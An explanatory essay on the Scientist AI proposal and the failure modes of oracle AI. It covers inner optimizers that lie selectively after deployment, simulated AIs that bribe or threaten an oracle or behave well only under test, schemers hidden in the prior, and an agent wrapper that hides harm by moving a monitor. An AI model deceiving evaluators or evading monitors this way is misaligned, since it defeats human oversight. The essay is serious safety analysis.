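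But neural networks don't make errors equally in every direction. Training corrects some mistakes quickly and barely touches others. If J is barely sensitive to the 30 dangerous directions, a typical Predictor might already have 10 per cent of its deviation there, and the formula would give no protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the exponent "can collapse" if harmful deviations line up with directions in which the loss is nearly flat. The vanishingly small numbers therefore depend on J being sensitive to the errors that matter, and nobody can check that until someone chooses J.

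### A random motive and a random network

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a motive picked at random would probably be dangerous. Randomness helps the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues, which starts from a randomly initialized network that they expect to have no coherent motive at all. The two claims are compatible because most goals could be bad for people while most networks have no goals.

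Training doesn't return a random network, though. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (eliciting latent knowledge), Bengio (2025) uses the game of Go to show how rare purposeful behaviour is. If only about 1 move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play produces a winning game with probability 10⁻²⁰⁰. Yet Go programs beat the best human players because training rewards them for winning, which leads to policies that would almost never arise by chance.

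Even if dangerous Predictors are rare among random networks, training could still find one, because accurate Predictors are also astronomically rare and the plan depends on training finding one of those. The theorem therefore compares only Predictors with the same loss. It holds only if training for accuracy doesn't produce dangerous aims as a by-product.

The large exponents make the case look more one-sided than it is. A goal is a short rule that can generate thirty errors, which would take a long list to specify if they were unrelated. A Predictor that can forecast what people and companies will do already represents plans, motives and deception, so it may need little more to answer as a schemer would. However, a rule that slanted every answer about harm would make the Predictor much less accurate, so training would push against it. A rule that produced lies only when they mattered could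 survive training, but it would have to include a way to recognise those occasions. Nobody has measured how common such rules are among accurate networks.

### An optimizer inside the Predictor

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues described an inner optimizer as a goal-pursuing process that training produces inside a model without anyone specifying it. Such a process could behave well under the outer objective because doing so serves its own goal. The objection to Scientist AI is that J rewards honest forecasts, but training on it might produce a planner that forecasts honestly for now and could later lie to serve its own goal.

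Bengio and colleagues reply that the source of the errors doesn't matter, because the Predictor has to misjudge the same thirty updates to let the back door through, whether the cause is an inner optimizer or a plain mistake. Predictors that do so are rare in their band. An optimizer with a harmless goal isn't their concern, and one with a harmful goal must either show up in the explanations that people can audit or sustain a pattern of false estimates, which they describe as "high-loss" behaviour.

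That description seems wrong for a selective liar. Suppose that 1 per cent of the training questions concern harm, and that 30 in every million of those concern the back door. If the Predictor reports a 1 per cent risk on those 30 where the posterior is 50 per cent, each lie has a loss of 1.61, by the measure of distance used for the volcano, but together the lies add only about 0.0000005 to the average. Answering 45 per cent instead of 30 per cent on every question would add about 100,000 times as much. The lies would barely change J, so the liar could fall in almost any band, including one that people would consider excellent. Elsewhere Bengio and colleagues accept that localized errors like these are still possible within a band. The protection then has to come from the rarity of the pattern, because the loss adds very little.

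An inner optimizer might also avoid any loss in training by lying only after deployment. The Predictor keeps no memory, but it might not need one to tell that it has been deployed. A question about an update released after training would show that its training data are old, and any history of earlier questions that the scaffold supplies might show this too. LawZero's dropout experiment also suggests that a model might be able to tell training from use. Such a Predictor would score perfectly on every training question. It would still count as dangerous under the theorem, because the definition covers the whole deployment, but the trainers would not see the danger in their estimate of J.

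A weaker result doesn't depend on C_bad. If the Predictor converges on the exact posterior, it becomes as safe as the posterior, whatever intermediate states it passed through. Bengio and colleagues offer this as a fallback for readers who doubt the assumption about enrichment. It requires that a system using the exact posterior would stay within A_safe, which they leave designers to check or assume in each case. If that condition failed, Predictors close to the posterior would probably be dangerous too, so R_shell would be near 1 in the best band and the main theorem would not be useful either.

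### What the Predictor knows but doesn't report

In 2021 Paul Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to make a model's answers reflect what it internally believes. The Predictor might have worked out internally that the thirty updates create a back door, and still answer like a competent engineer who had missed it. Its past data might contain nothing that contradicts that answer. Anyone whose safety argument relies on honest outputs has to explain why those outputs would match the model's internal knowledge.

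Part of the reply is that Scientist AI reasons through explicit statements. The Explainer might propose "Update 14 sends data to a server that the makers didn't list". Suppose that the Predictor gives this an 80 per cent chance, puts the risk of H at 40 per cent if it is true, and puts it at 1 per cent if it is false. Those answers imply a risk of

0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.32

A direct answer of 1 per cent would contradict them, and J penalises contradictions. To maintain the lie, the Predictor would also have to lie about the unlisted server, and then about the network logs that mention it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a chain of reasoning can't be plausible at every step and harmful in its conclusion without increasing the loss. This makes lying harder, though the increase is again small if the chain rarely comes up in training. The penalty also depends on the Explainer raising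 the right statement, and the Explainer doesn't have to be neutral.

Scientist AI's designers concede that the problem is partly unsolved, because a network could hold beliefs that no statement captures. They argue that their guarantee doesn't need a full solution, since such beliefs can do harm only through wrong estimates, which the theorem already counts.

Bengio's talk makes a different argument, which treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". Its training data contain only statements known to be true, so with enough data and computing power its confident answers should be correct. Bengio describes an asymmetry in which the system may fail to mention things it could have deduced, but won't lie when it claims to be sure.

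Questions about harm rarely have certain answers, so the Scientist AI proposal uses questions about probability instead. It may be impossible to prove or refute that "outsiders will take control of the grid", but the data and the prior determine whether "the posterior probability that they will is below 0.1 per cent". The guardrail can release an answer only when the Predictor confidently labels this second claim true, and treat "unknown" as a no. The company then loses some useful updates, but withholding an answer doesn't open the back door.

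This is a sensible rule for handling ignorance but a weaker defence against scheming, because confident answers are guaranteed to be correct only in the limit of unlimited data and computing, and a schemer would be a problem before then. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that neural nets are "never going to be perfect" and that Scientist AI would therefore estimate how far to trust its own answers and reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. But the same network estimates both the risk and its own confidence, so a Predictor that misreported the risk could also misreport its confidence.

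When someone at the talk asked which part of the plan might prove hardest, Bengio named the meaning of the hidden variables. He has arguments that their meaning shouldn't drift away from the words that name them, but he said he couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested tests that compare how the Predictor and an ordinary language model use a statement. Such tests would catch a Predictor for which "back door" had come to mean something strange. They would be less useful against one that took every statement to mean "engineers would say that", because an ordinary language model learned its usage from what people say.

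### Testing for rarity

The formal argument can be tested. Researchers would train many small Predictors from different random starts, sort them by loss, and search narrow loss bands for dangerous ones by trying to provoke failures. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could also test whether gradients or other quantities available to the training algorithm predict which Predictors in a band are dangerous. If they do, K_B(t) is large, and training could accidentally produce more dangerous Predictors. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adding controlled noise to training might make such accidents less likely, but they have not yet tested this.

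Failing to find a dangerous Predictor would prove much less than finding one. The arithmetic of the 2012 spot checks also applies to training runs. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 run in a million produces a dangerous Predictor, researchers would need about 3 million independent runs without producing one, and they would have to recognise a dangerous Predictor when they saw it. Bengio and colleagues accept that experiments can show that R_shell isn't small but can't certify that it is, and that nobody can compute R_shell or C_bad directly. For a large Predictor, the reassurance has to come from theory.

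Outside assessments have focused on the guardrail. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues that a Scientist AI can't reliably filter out every harmful prompt to a more powerful agent, and questions why anyone would use the untrusted agent if the filter were about as capable. The theorem doesn't answer this objection, because it excludes adversarial questions and covers only aims that arise inside the Predictor.

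*AI Safety* (2026) is more favourable. It treats Scientist AI as one part of a wider system, in which the Predictor anticipates risks, such as those of deploying a software patch, and independent verification and operational controls cover the rest. For the power company, that would mean continuing to have engineers take updates apart, and perhaps also asking a second Predictor. If each training run had a 9 per cent chance of producing a dangerous Predictor and the runs failed independently, both would be dangerous less than 1 per cent of the time. But two Predictors trained on the same data under the same objective could easily share a gap, just as the two oracles with the same aims would both have said "yes". Bengio and colleagues prove their result for a single Predictor and leave the behaviour of several together for later work.

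## A dangerous mind simulated inside the oracle

An oracle with no bad aims could still be dangerous because of what it computes while working out an answer. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom illustrated this in 2012 with the example of asking an oracle whether another AI is safe, a question people would very much want to ask.

A port considering an AI called Harbourmaster to run its cranes and direct its ships might give an oracle the AI's code and ask whether installing it would lead to a disaster. No general method can work out what every program will do from its code alone, so the oracle may decide to run Harbourmaster internally, in a simulated port with simulated ships. The oracle then contains a second AI, which is dangerous if installing Harbourmaster would lead to a disaster.

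### Bribes, threats and good behaviour

Harbourmaster might work out that it is inside the oracle and offer it a deal. Suppose the oracle thinks a disaster is 60 per cent likely. Reporting 1 per cent instead would raise its expected log loss on that question from 0.67 to 2.77. In return for the false report, Harbourmaster offers forecasting help that would cut the oracle's loss by 0.1 on each of its next thousand questions. The deal would add about 2 to the oracle's total loss and remove 100, so an oracle that aimed for long-run accuracy would accept. Resetting the oracle after each answer would prevent this deal, but not one about other questions in the same batch.

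Harbourmaster could also threaten to make its decisions by coin flip. The oracle could then do no better than 50 per cent on yes-or-no questions about them, for a loss of 0.69 each time. The threat matters only if the copy the port installs would carry it out. But that copy runs the same code and may have the same reasons to follow through, so the oracle might have to treat the threat as credible.

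Harbourmaster might not need to influence the oracle. If it suspects that the port is simulated, it can behave well until it is somewhere real. The oracle would then truthfully report good behaviour, and the port would install a dangerous system. Bengio and colleagues cite experiments in which current AI systems detected that they were being evaluated and adjusted their behaviour, which is some evidence for this worry.

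Bribes and threats work on an oracle that acts to raise its future score. The Predictor's designers intend it to have no such goal, and it would have no memory of the bargain when the next question came. An offer from Harbourmaster would also be evidence about Harbourmaster, so if the Predictor predicts that Harbourmaster would offer bribes, it should raise its estimate of the danger.

The Predictor can also account for faked good behaviour. Suppose that 20 per cent of AIs like Harbourmaster are schemers, and that schemers and decent systems both pass a simulated test 99 per cent of the time. Passing is then no evidence either way, so the probability that Harbourmaster is a schemer should stay at 20 per cent. If schemers passed only 90 per cent of the time, a pass would lower the figure to about 18.5 per cent. This adjustment requires a rough estimate of how often schemers pass, and the data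 will count any uncaught schemer as a decent system.

All this relies on a difference between predicting an agent and being one. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues argued that modelling agents, including people, doesn't require the modeller to be an agent. A criminologist, for example, can forecast burglaries without wanting to commit them. But the criminologist works from summaries and statistics, and the distinction is harder to maintain if the only way to predict an AI is to run it in full. A neural network does a limited amount of computing each time it answers, so it could hardly run a large AI for long. But if the scaffold called a separate simulation program, that program would be running a real Harbourmaster, and the port would again be relying on a box to contain it.

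### People who exist for the length of a question

The port might also ask how its dockworkers would react to losing their jobs. To answer very accurately, an oracle might simulate each worker in enough detail that the simulations could think and feel. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried that such an oracle would create people and delete them as soon as it had its answer. If it simulated 400 workers 10,000 times to estimate the chance of a strike, it would create and delete 4 million people for one question. Resetting the oracle, normally a sensible precaution, would also delete any simulated people still inside it.

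Nobody knows whether a simulated person would be conscious, and many forecasts don't require simulating anyone. Insurers, for example, predict how many of their customers will die next year without simulating any of them. The worry is greatest for detailed questions about particular people, where averages don't help much.

A rule telling the oracle to protect humans could make things worse. If the rule covered simulated people, the oracle would have a reason to keep them running, and therefore to resist resets and look for more computers to run them on. It might even expand beyond its box to do so. If the rule left simulated people out, it would give the oracle no reason to treat them well. As with "Stay in the box", the rule's effect depends on how its key term is defined, in this case "human".

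Bengio and colleagues do not discuss the moral standing of simulated minds in their formal argument, and no heading in their 2025 paper refers to it. Their design might reduce the problem by accident, because it penalizes theories that need heavy computation, and a theory that tracks every thought of 400 dockworkers needs a great deal. The Predictor also has no rule about protecting humans that could lead it to expand.

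The guardrail doesn't solve this problem because it checks an answer only after the simulation has run. A scaffold that addressed the problem would need a check before the computation starts, and someone would have to decide which computations count as people.

### A theory with a schemer in it

A dangerous mind might also enter the Predictor's calculations when nobody has asked about an AI. The Predictor's target is an average over all the programs, or causal models, in its prior. If the models are treated as rivals, the answer to a question y is

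Pₙ(y) = Σ Pₙ(W) × P(y | W)

where the sum runs over the models W. Some of these programs might account for the data by way of an agent with goals of its own.

Two theories could explain the port's records. The honest theory explains them by ordinary causes, such as tides, trade and bugs, and puts the chance of a Harbourmaster disaster at 60 per cent. The scheming theory contains an agent that gives every past record the same probability as the honest theory does, but answers 0.1 per cent when asked about Harbourmaster. Because these probabilities match across the whole dataset, Bayes' rule multiplies the two theories' weights by the same factors, and the ratio between them stays what it was in the prior.

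A suitable prior for Scientist AI would favour shorter programs, and in the usual version each extra bit halves a program's weight. Here is what happens to the answer if these are the only two theories:

| Length of the scheming theory | Its weight relative to the honest theory | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits longer | About 1 to 1,000,000 | 60% |
| 10 bits longer | 1 to 1,024 | 59.9% |
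| The same | 1 to 1 | 30% |
| 6 bits shorter | 64 to 1 | 1% |
| 10 bits shorter | 1,024 to 1 | 0.16% |

Averaging gives some protection, because a schemer can hide a large risk only if it has many times the weight of the honest theory. If the two had equal weight, the port would still see a 30 per cent chance of disaster and presumably not buy.

The first row may understate the risk, because there could be many scheming theories. Adding 20 bits to the honest program can produce as many as a million different programs, which together could weigh as much as the honest one. If one in a thousand of them were a working schemer, the schemers' combined share would be about a thousandth instead of a millionth. That is still small, so the dispute is mainly about whether a scheming theory could be shorter than the honest one.

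### Why the schemer's program might be shorter

Paul Christiano argued in a 2016 blog post that an oracle could end up simulating a dangerous mind. Mark Xu credits him with the argument and explains it at greater length in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, covers every program that outputs a string of symbols when run without any input. It gives each program a weight proportional to 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, regardless of how long the program takes to run. The probability of a string is the total weight of the programs that produce it.

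The argument starts with programs that simulate whole universes. Even a vast universe can have short laws, so some of these programs have a lot of weight in the Solomonoff prior. Intelligent beings evolve in some of the simulated universes. They could work out that people in other universes use the prior to make important decisions, and that they can influence it by controlling the part of their own universe that the program outputs. They could then make that part match what those people have observed so far, and make it deviate when a prediction matters most.

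*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a prediction that would be a tempting target for a scheming mind simulated inside the predictor. People give the predictor data from a sensor and ask it for the next symbols, which a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They would get the results of a year's thought immediately and act on them. The scheming mind would need to make only that one prediction wrong.

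The schemers' program can be shorter because the honest program has to specify where in its universe the data come from. Suppose that the laws of physics take 300 bits and pointing to the port's sensors takes another 100, for a total of 400. The schemers' program also needs 300 bits for its laws, but its output can be read from somewhere that takes only 60 bits to describe. Its inhabitants divide their efforts equally among the billion or so sensors that they think important decisions depend on, so each sensor gets a billionth of the program's weight, which is equivalent to adding another 30 bits. The total is 390 bits, 10 fewer than for the honest program, so the schemers outweigh the honest program by 1,024 to 1.

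These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The inhabitants would do worse if their universe had no simple place to read from, or if they had to spread their efforts over a trillion sensors, which would lose them 40 bits and cancel their advantage. They would do better if they were good at guessing which decisions mattered.

### Replies to Christiano and Xu

One reply is that the prior would be right to take such schemers seriously. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Cole Wyeth describes this as his earlier view, which he has since changed to some extent. If good reasoning implies that someone may be simulating us and about to interfere with what we see, we should expect interference too, and a predictor isn't under attack just because it expects the same. This reply doesn't help the port much, because the port wants to know what Harbourmaster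 would do in the ordinary world and would get an answer mostly about simulators.

A reader of Wyeth's post suggests that this may be more a problem of decision theory than of evidence. People could accept that they might be in a simulation and still refuse to do what the simulators want. If they were known to refuse, nobody would have much reason to simulate them. This might work for a person making a decision, but a guardrail compares a probability with a threshold, and that probability would still include the chance that simulators interfere. Someone would have to build the refusal into the question, for instance by asking how likely a disaster is if no simulator interferes.

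The most practical objection is about computing power. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist says in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* that Christiano's argument never made sense to him. The schemers are one small part of the predictor's calculation, yet they have to understand the predictor well enough to control it. The argument therefore works only if manipulating the prior takes much less computing power than using it. A defender of the argument agreed in the comments on the post that the schemers must use a more efficient method than the predictor that contains them, but replied that such differences in efficiency are very common, because the same problem nearly always has both slow and fast solutions.

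Both sides seem right, but about different predictors. A machine that tries every program up to 400 bits long is very inefficient, and beings who did ordinary science inside one of those programs could match its forecasts with a tiny fraction of the computation. They could not do this inside a predictor that was already close to the most efficient method. Scientist AI would use a trained neural network instead of a brute-force search, which should bring it closer to that method, but nobody has shown how close such networks come.

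A limit on running time removes the universe simulators more directly, since a program that must evolve a civilization before making its first forecast will run out of time. A commenter on Wyeth's post prefers a version of the prior that limits both running time and program length. A predictor using this prior has a total prediction error at most K bits greater than that of any efficient program within the limits, where K is the length of that program. If the honest program is 400 bits long, the extra error is at most 400 bits over the predictor's whole lifetime.

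But a schemer can tell many lies within 400 bits. Giving a probability of about 1 in 1,000 to something that then happens uses 10 bits, so the limit allows 40 such lies. Each exposed lie also divides the schemer's weight by about 1,000 relative to an honest theory that predicted the event, so a schemer with a 10-bit lead would lose that lead after one. This is a good defence for ordinary forecasts, where the truth comes out, but it doesn't help if the first lie leads to an irreversible disaster. Scientist AI also wouldn't learn from an exposed lie until its designers trained a new Predictor.

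### What Scientist AI's designers say about hidden agendas

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues discussed Christiano's concern directly. They claimed that the prior would favour honest theories, because a theory with a hidden agent needs extra bits to describe the agent and its goals. Ten extra bits would reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably need many more. They also claimed that the agent would make the theory predict worse, because the approximating network never has enough computing power, and using some of it to plan a takeover would make other forecasts less precise. They called these two effects a double penalty, but said that the threat needs more research.

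This argument is convincing when someone makes a schemer by adding an agenda to an honest theory, since the result is always longer. But Christiano's schemers come from a program that is a different theory of the data, and the agent evolves when the program runs instead of being written into it. The double penalty also penalizes the schemer for the computation it spends on planning, which is fair if the honest theory uses the available computing power about as well as the schemer does. Nostalgebraist and the commenter disagreed over this same question of efficiency.

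The other features of Scientist AI may be better defences than the double penalty. The penalty on heavy computation counts against any program that simulates a universe. The designers also define a causal model as a program that takes the name of a variable, such as "the tide at the port on 3 March", and returns the mechanism behind it. The name already identifies the place and the time, so the honest theory doesn't need 100 bits to locate the sensor. If the schemers' program got no shorter, the honest theory in the example above would then be 90 bits shorter than it. Bengio and colleagues don't make this comparison, and a theory in which a hidden agent produced all the records would still be possible.

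The assumption that future events share their mechanisms with past ones also makes a sudden switch harder, because the schemer can't bring in a new mechanism for the Harbourmaster question. A switch is still possible, because an old mechanism could contain a condition that was never met in the past records.

People could also read the theories. Bengio and colleagues expect short theories to be simple cause-and-effect relationships, in words or mathematics, that users can question in as much detail as they like. The system could in principle propose an opaque machine-learning model as a theory, but only as a last resort, because its parameters would make it very long. A million parameters of 16 bits each would take up 16 million bits, so the penalty on length would weigh heavily against a theory that hid a schemer in such a model.

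A short theory isn't always transparent, though. An auditor reading the program for one of Christiano's universes would see a few lines of unfamiliar physics and no mention of anyone living there. Bengio and colleagues also expect many direct answers to remain hard to interpret, much as a physicist can picture how water will flow without being able to explain the intuition.

### When the posterior itself is the problem

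By 2026 Bengio and colleagues had a more general answer. They say the posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent, because conditioning on data gives it no goal for its own answers. If a theory with a malicious agent did come to dominate the posterior, people could detect it by asking the Predictor how it explains the data. The system would also become more cautious, because such a theory predicts that the agent will do harm, and the guardrail would then withhold more answers.

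The argument about caution works for a malicious agent out in the world. If the leading theory is that Harbourmaster secretly wants to sink ships, the Predictor will report a high risk, which is what the port needs. But in the scheming theory, a scheming agent produces the forecasts, and it puts the probability of harm at 0.1 per cent. That theory makes the guardrail less cautious because it gives a low probability of harm exactly when the schemer wants one.

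Detection is more likely to work. In the exact posterior, a theory's weight is a probability that the agent inside the theory cannot change. An auditor who could describe the scheming theory precisely could ask how likely it was and get the right answer. Vaguer questions, such as whether a hidden agent is influencing the records, get less reliable answers, because the scheming theory may assign false ones.

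Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with the same loss. They also say this sparsity argument covers a posterior that explains the data through a hidden strategic actor. They later describe the case more narrowly, as a Predictor that gives a hidden malicious agent more weight than the posterior does.

The argument covers that narrower case. If the posterior gives the scheming theory a weight of one in a million and a trained Predictor behaves as if the weight were 98 per cent, the Predictor is far from its target on the Harbourmaster question and on any others the schemer cares about. Such a Predictor may be rare. But if the posterior gives the scheming theory 99.9 per cent, a Predictor that answers 0.16 per cent has made no error. The theorem's definition of danger also uses the posterior's probabilities, so this Predictor wouldn't count as dangerous.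 The exact posterior passes the symmetry test for hidden preferences, but that doesn't help, because the test takes the prior as given.

The argument then depends on the prior being neutral, which Bengio and colleagues list among the ingredients of their safety case. They expect that under a broad prior most mechanisms won't have the structure that a difficult, harmful plan needs. That is plausible as a claim about the number of mechanisms, but the posterior weights them by length and fit, and Christiano claims that a few short ones could outweigh the rest. If he were right about Scientist AI's prior, extra computing power would make the system more dangerous by bringing the Predictor closer to 0.16 per cent.

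## A truthful oracle misused or built into an agent

People could do harm with the Predictor even if its prior is sound, its training works, and it reports the posterior without pursuing any goal. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recognised this problem with oracles in 2012. Some answers are dangerous to know, an oracle gives its owners power over everyone else, and competition rewards developers who drop their precautions.

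### Answers that are dangerous to know

A plant breeder might ask an oracle whether a certain mutation would let a fungus infect a new variety of wheat, so they can fix the weakness before farmers plant the seed. An honest oracle would give the same probability to a saboteur, who could use it to destroy the harvest.

The 2012 precaution of asking only questions that the operators could eventually solve themselves also limits misuse a little, because a saboteur gains less from an answer that people could work out anyway. But it rules out many of the questions people would want a superhuman oracle to answer, and a saboteur may need no more help than getting an answer in a minute instead of ten years.

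Fornasiere and colleagues accept that people could misuse Scientist AI and say that access will need to be restricted and regulated. They are still optimistic about a public version with only two constraints. Users could ask questions only in "fact mode", and they couldn't ask how agents would behave. The second constraint stops someone from asking what an expert chemist would do to make LSD, which is a request for a recipe phrased as a prediction. Another copy of the system would filter out these questions, along with any others whose answers were likely to cause serious harm.

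The breeder's question satisfies both constraints because it is about a fungus and asks for a fact. The ban on questions about agents would also block harmless ones, such as whether farmers will buy the new seed. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the harm filter, which can't easily distinguish a breeder from a saboteur.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people who ask about the fungus is a saboteur, and that a saboteur with the answer has a 20 per cent chance of ruining the harvest. Answering one anonymous person then adds 0.002 percentage points to the risk. If the risk started at 0.1 per cent, its log-odds rise by only 0.02, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would release the answer. But if the system answers 50,000 people, the chance of a ruined harvest is about 63 per cent.

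The scaffold could avoid this by asking the Predictor what would happen if it answered everyone who asked the question. The scaffold would then refuse the breeder too, unless it knew who was asking. Restricting access to registered breeders would help, because the system would face far fewer saboteurs. Someone would have to decide who could register, and someone also has to set the threshold, which Bengio described in his 80,000 Hours interview as a choice for society about how much risk to accept.

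### The people who own it

A guardrail doesn't restrain the people who run it. An owner who wanted to hoard money or computers could delete its rule against hoarding, which is easy to do when the code is readable.

Honesty may even make the system more useful to a dictator. Dictators tend to get poor information because their subordinates are afraid to give them bad news. A dictator with an honest Predictor would learn which protests were likely to spread and which generals were likely to defect.

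Bengio now thinks a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he believes he has found a technical way to avoid such an accident. He also pointed out that someone who wanted AI to replace humanity could remove the guardrail or tell the system to fend for itself. His remedy is a treaty whose members would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate other countries.

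Robert Wiblin, the podcast's host, objected that ten or twenty governments might join forces to oppress the rest of the world, or that one of them might take over the group. Bengio replied that the coalition should start with democracies that commit to a clear mission, but said he couldn't guarantee it would work. Sharing control should make abuse harder, but only if members can check what the others are doing with their systems. Bengio says far too few people are working on ways to verify this.

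### What the 2026 argument leaves out

Bengio and colleagues say their formal argument doesn't cover misuse or several kinds of harm that can occur without ill intent. For example, a farmers' cooperative might ask whether it can spray a new fungicide on its wheat without killing the fish in a nearby river.

The Predictor might be wrong. If nobody has tested the fungicide in cold water, the posterior chance of a fish kill might be 1 per cent even though the spray is deadly. The theorem's definition of safety depends only on the posterior.

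Someone might also have tampered with the prior or the data. If the manufacturer built the Predictor and left out its own failed trials, the Predictor could match its target perfectly and still approve the spray. The argument assumes that nobody has selected the data or the prior to steer the answers, but this can't be checked from the training objective.

A cooperative determined to get approval could reword its question thousands of times until the Predictor made a mistake in its favour. Bengio and colleagues leave defences against such adversarial queries to future work, and Bengio said in the interview that a fully adversarial case is "hopeless" because no guardrail is perfect.

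The argument also covers only one Predictor at a time. Suppose that ten cooperatives along the river each have their own, and that each spraying alone would raise the chance of a fish kill from 1 to 1.5 per cent. That is an increase of 0.41 in log-odds, so a threshold of 0.5 would allow all ten to spray. If the log-odds increases added up, the chance of a fish kill would be about 38 per cent.

A theorem about one component can reasonably exclude these problems. But leaving out honest mistakes is a serious omission for a guardrail, because much of its job is to prevent accidents. Some of the same researchers had already studied how to limit the damage from such mistakes.

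### Listening to the most worried theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) try to put an upper limit on the true chance of harm when nobody knows which theory of the world is true. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence, one of whom is right. Averaging their opinions could drown out a correct member who predicts disaster. Following the most worried member would be safe, but every proposal would then depend on whoever had the wildest fears. As a compromise, the paper proposes following the most worried member whose theory is still plausible.

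Here are four invented theories about the fungicide:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of a fish kill | Probability as a share of the total for it and all likelier theories |
|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks down in sunlight | 60% | 1% | 100% |
| It sticks to the soil | 25% | 2% | 29% |
| It lasts longer in cold water | 12% | 40% | 12% |
| It turns into something worse | 3% | 90% | 3% |

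The average chance of a fish kill is 8.6 per cent, so a guardrail that blocked anything above 10 per cent would let the cooperative spray. The 2024 method instead keeps every theory whose share in the last column is at least α, a number the designers choose, and uses the highest chance of harm among them. (This α is unrelated to the log-odds threshold.) The method gives a 2 per cent chance of a fish kill when α is 20 per cent, 40 per cent when α is 10 per cent, and 90 per cent when α is 1 per cent.

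The guarantee needs a small α. Let δ be the chance of failure that the designers will accept. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the set however much evidence arrives, and

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm | theory) in the set

This follows because evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. Suppose the true theory starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The inverse of its probability, initially 1,000, behaves like the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 5 per cent chance of ever rising twentyfold, a buyer could expect a profit by planning to sell when it did. So the chance that the true theory's probability ever falls to 1 in 20,000 is at most 5 per cent. With δ at 5 per cent and α below 1 in 20,000, the true theory therefore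 has at least a 95 per cent chance of always staying in the set.

This result holds even if the source of the data changes over time and the observations depend on one another. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version for independent observations from an unchanging source. It uses only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which is the cold-water theory in the example. After enough observations, that theory's estimate will be at least as high as the true chance of harm, but the result doesn't establish how many observations are enough.

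Both versions assume that the prior gives the true theory some probability, that somebody can calculate the posterior, and that the system has information about what counts as harm. The first assumption is demanding for a system like Scientist AI, whose prior covers a vast number of programs. If the true theory were a program of 100 bits and each bit halved its prior probability, α would have to be below about 4 × 10⁻³² to keep the chance of failure to 5 per cent. So many theories would then qualify that at least one would probably predict a disaster from almost anything the cooperative proposed.

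Their experiment shows the same trade-off on a small scale. An agent has up to 25 turns to collect as much reward as it can by choosing among ten levers. It knows ten features of each lever but has to infer from the rewards which features matter, which gives 1,024 possible theories. If any reward is too high, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the most profitable levers are also the most dangerous. The researchers designed this to resemble a business whose profits conflict with safety.

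Over 10,000 games per setting, a guardrail with α close to 0 blocked nearly everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1 it rarely blocked anything, and the machine often exploded. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes with less reward and more explosions. Since the 1,024 theories start out equally likely, a guarantee with a 5 per cent chance of failure needs α below about 1 in 20,000, where the guardrail blocks the most. The agent could calculate its probabilities exactly, which no system could do for a real river.

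The experiment also included a guardrail that was given the true chance of an explosion for each lever. The death rate was high when this guardrail allowed any action with a risk of up to 10 per cent, because 25 actions at 10 per cent each give a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. Exact risk estimates for each action are therefore not enough without a limit on the total risk.

The 2026 guardrail uses the average again, with margins for the Predictor's errors. This makes it more useful and easier to compute, but it would have approved the fungicide. The 2024 paper lists two open problems, finding cautious theories efficiently and limiting overcaution, and suggests that a mentor could show an agent which actions are harmless.

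### From answering to acting

Anyone with access to the Predictor could turn it into an agent with a short program. Suppose that the cooperative wants to reach a harvest target:

1. The program lists some possible actions.
2. It asks the Predictor how likely each action is to reach the target.
3. It discards any action that the guardrail considers too harmful.
4. It carries out the best remaining action, adds the result to the Predictor's context, and starts again.

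The Predictor might give these answers:

| Action | Chance of reaching the target | Chance that fish die | Chance that the river monitor records a fish kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant resistant seed | 55% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Spray the approved dose | 70% | 1% | 1% |
| Spray a triple dose and move the monitor upstream | 85% | 40% | 1% |

Without the guardrail, the program would spray the triple dose and move the monitor, even though the Predictor had answered truthfully throughout and had no goal of fooling the regulator. The program supplies the lasting goal, memory and ability to act that the Predictor lacks. If the target covered the next twenty years, the Predictor might also answer truthfully that buying the neighbours' land or preventing anyone from switching the program off would help. The program around the Predictor would then produce the resource-seeking that people feared in an oracle.

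A guardrail might also miss the danger to the fish. If all its data on fish kills came from the monitor, it couldn't tell "fish die" from "the monitor records that fish die", because the two have always gone together. Suppose it gives the first reading of "harm" a probability of 2 per cent and the second 98 per cent. Its average estimate for the triple dose is then 1.8 per cent, which would pass a 10 per cent limit. The 2024 method does better because, as long as the monitor has never failed, a small enough α will almost certainly keep both readings in the set, and the guardrail will use the 40 per cent estimate.

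Wiblin writes that the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI used to be that the world wants agents and Scientist AI isn't one. He also recalled an earlier criticism that it would be too easy to turn into an agent. In April 2026, Bengio told Wiblin he was extending the mathematics to an agent built from the honest Predictor, with the same kind of safety guarantee. The agent would estimate how likely an action was to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. It could learn from records of what any agent had done and what happened next, so it wouldn't need reinforcement learning.

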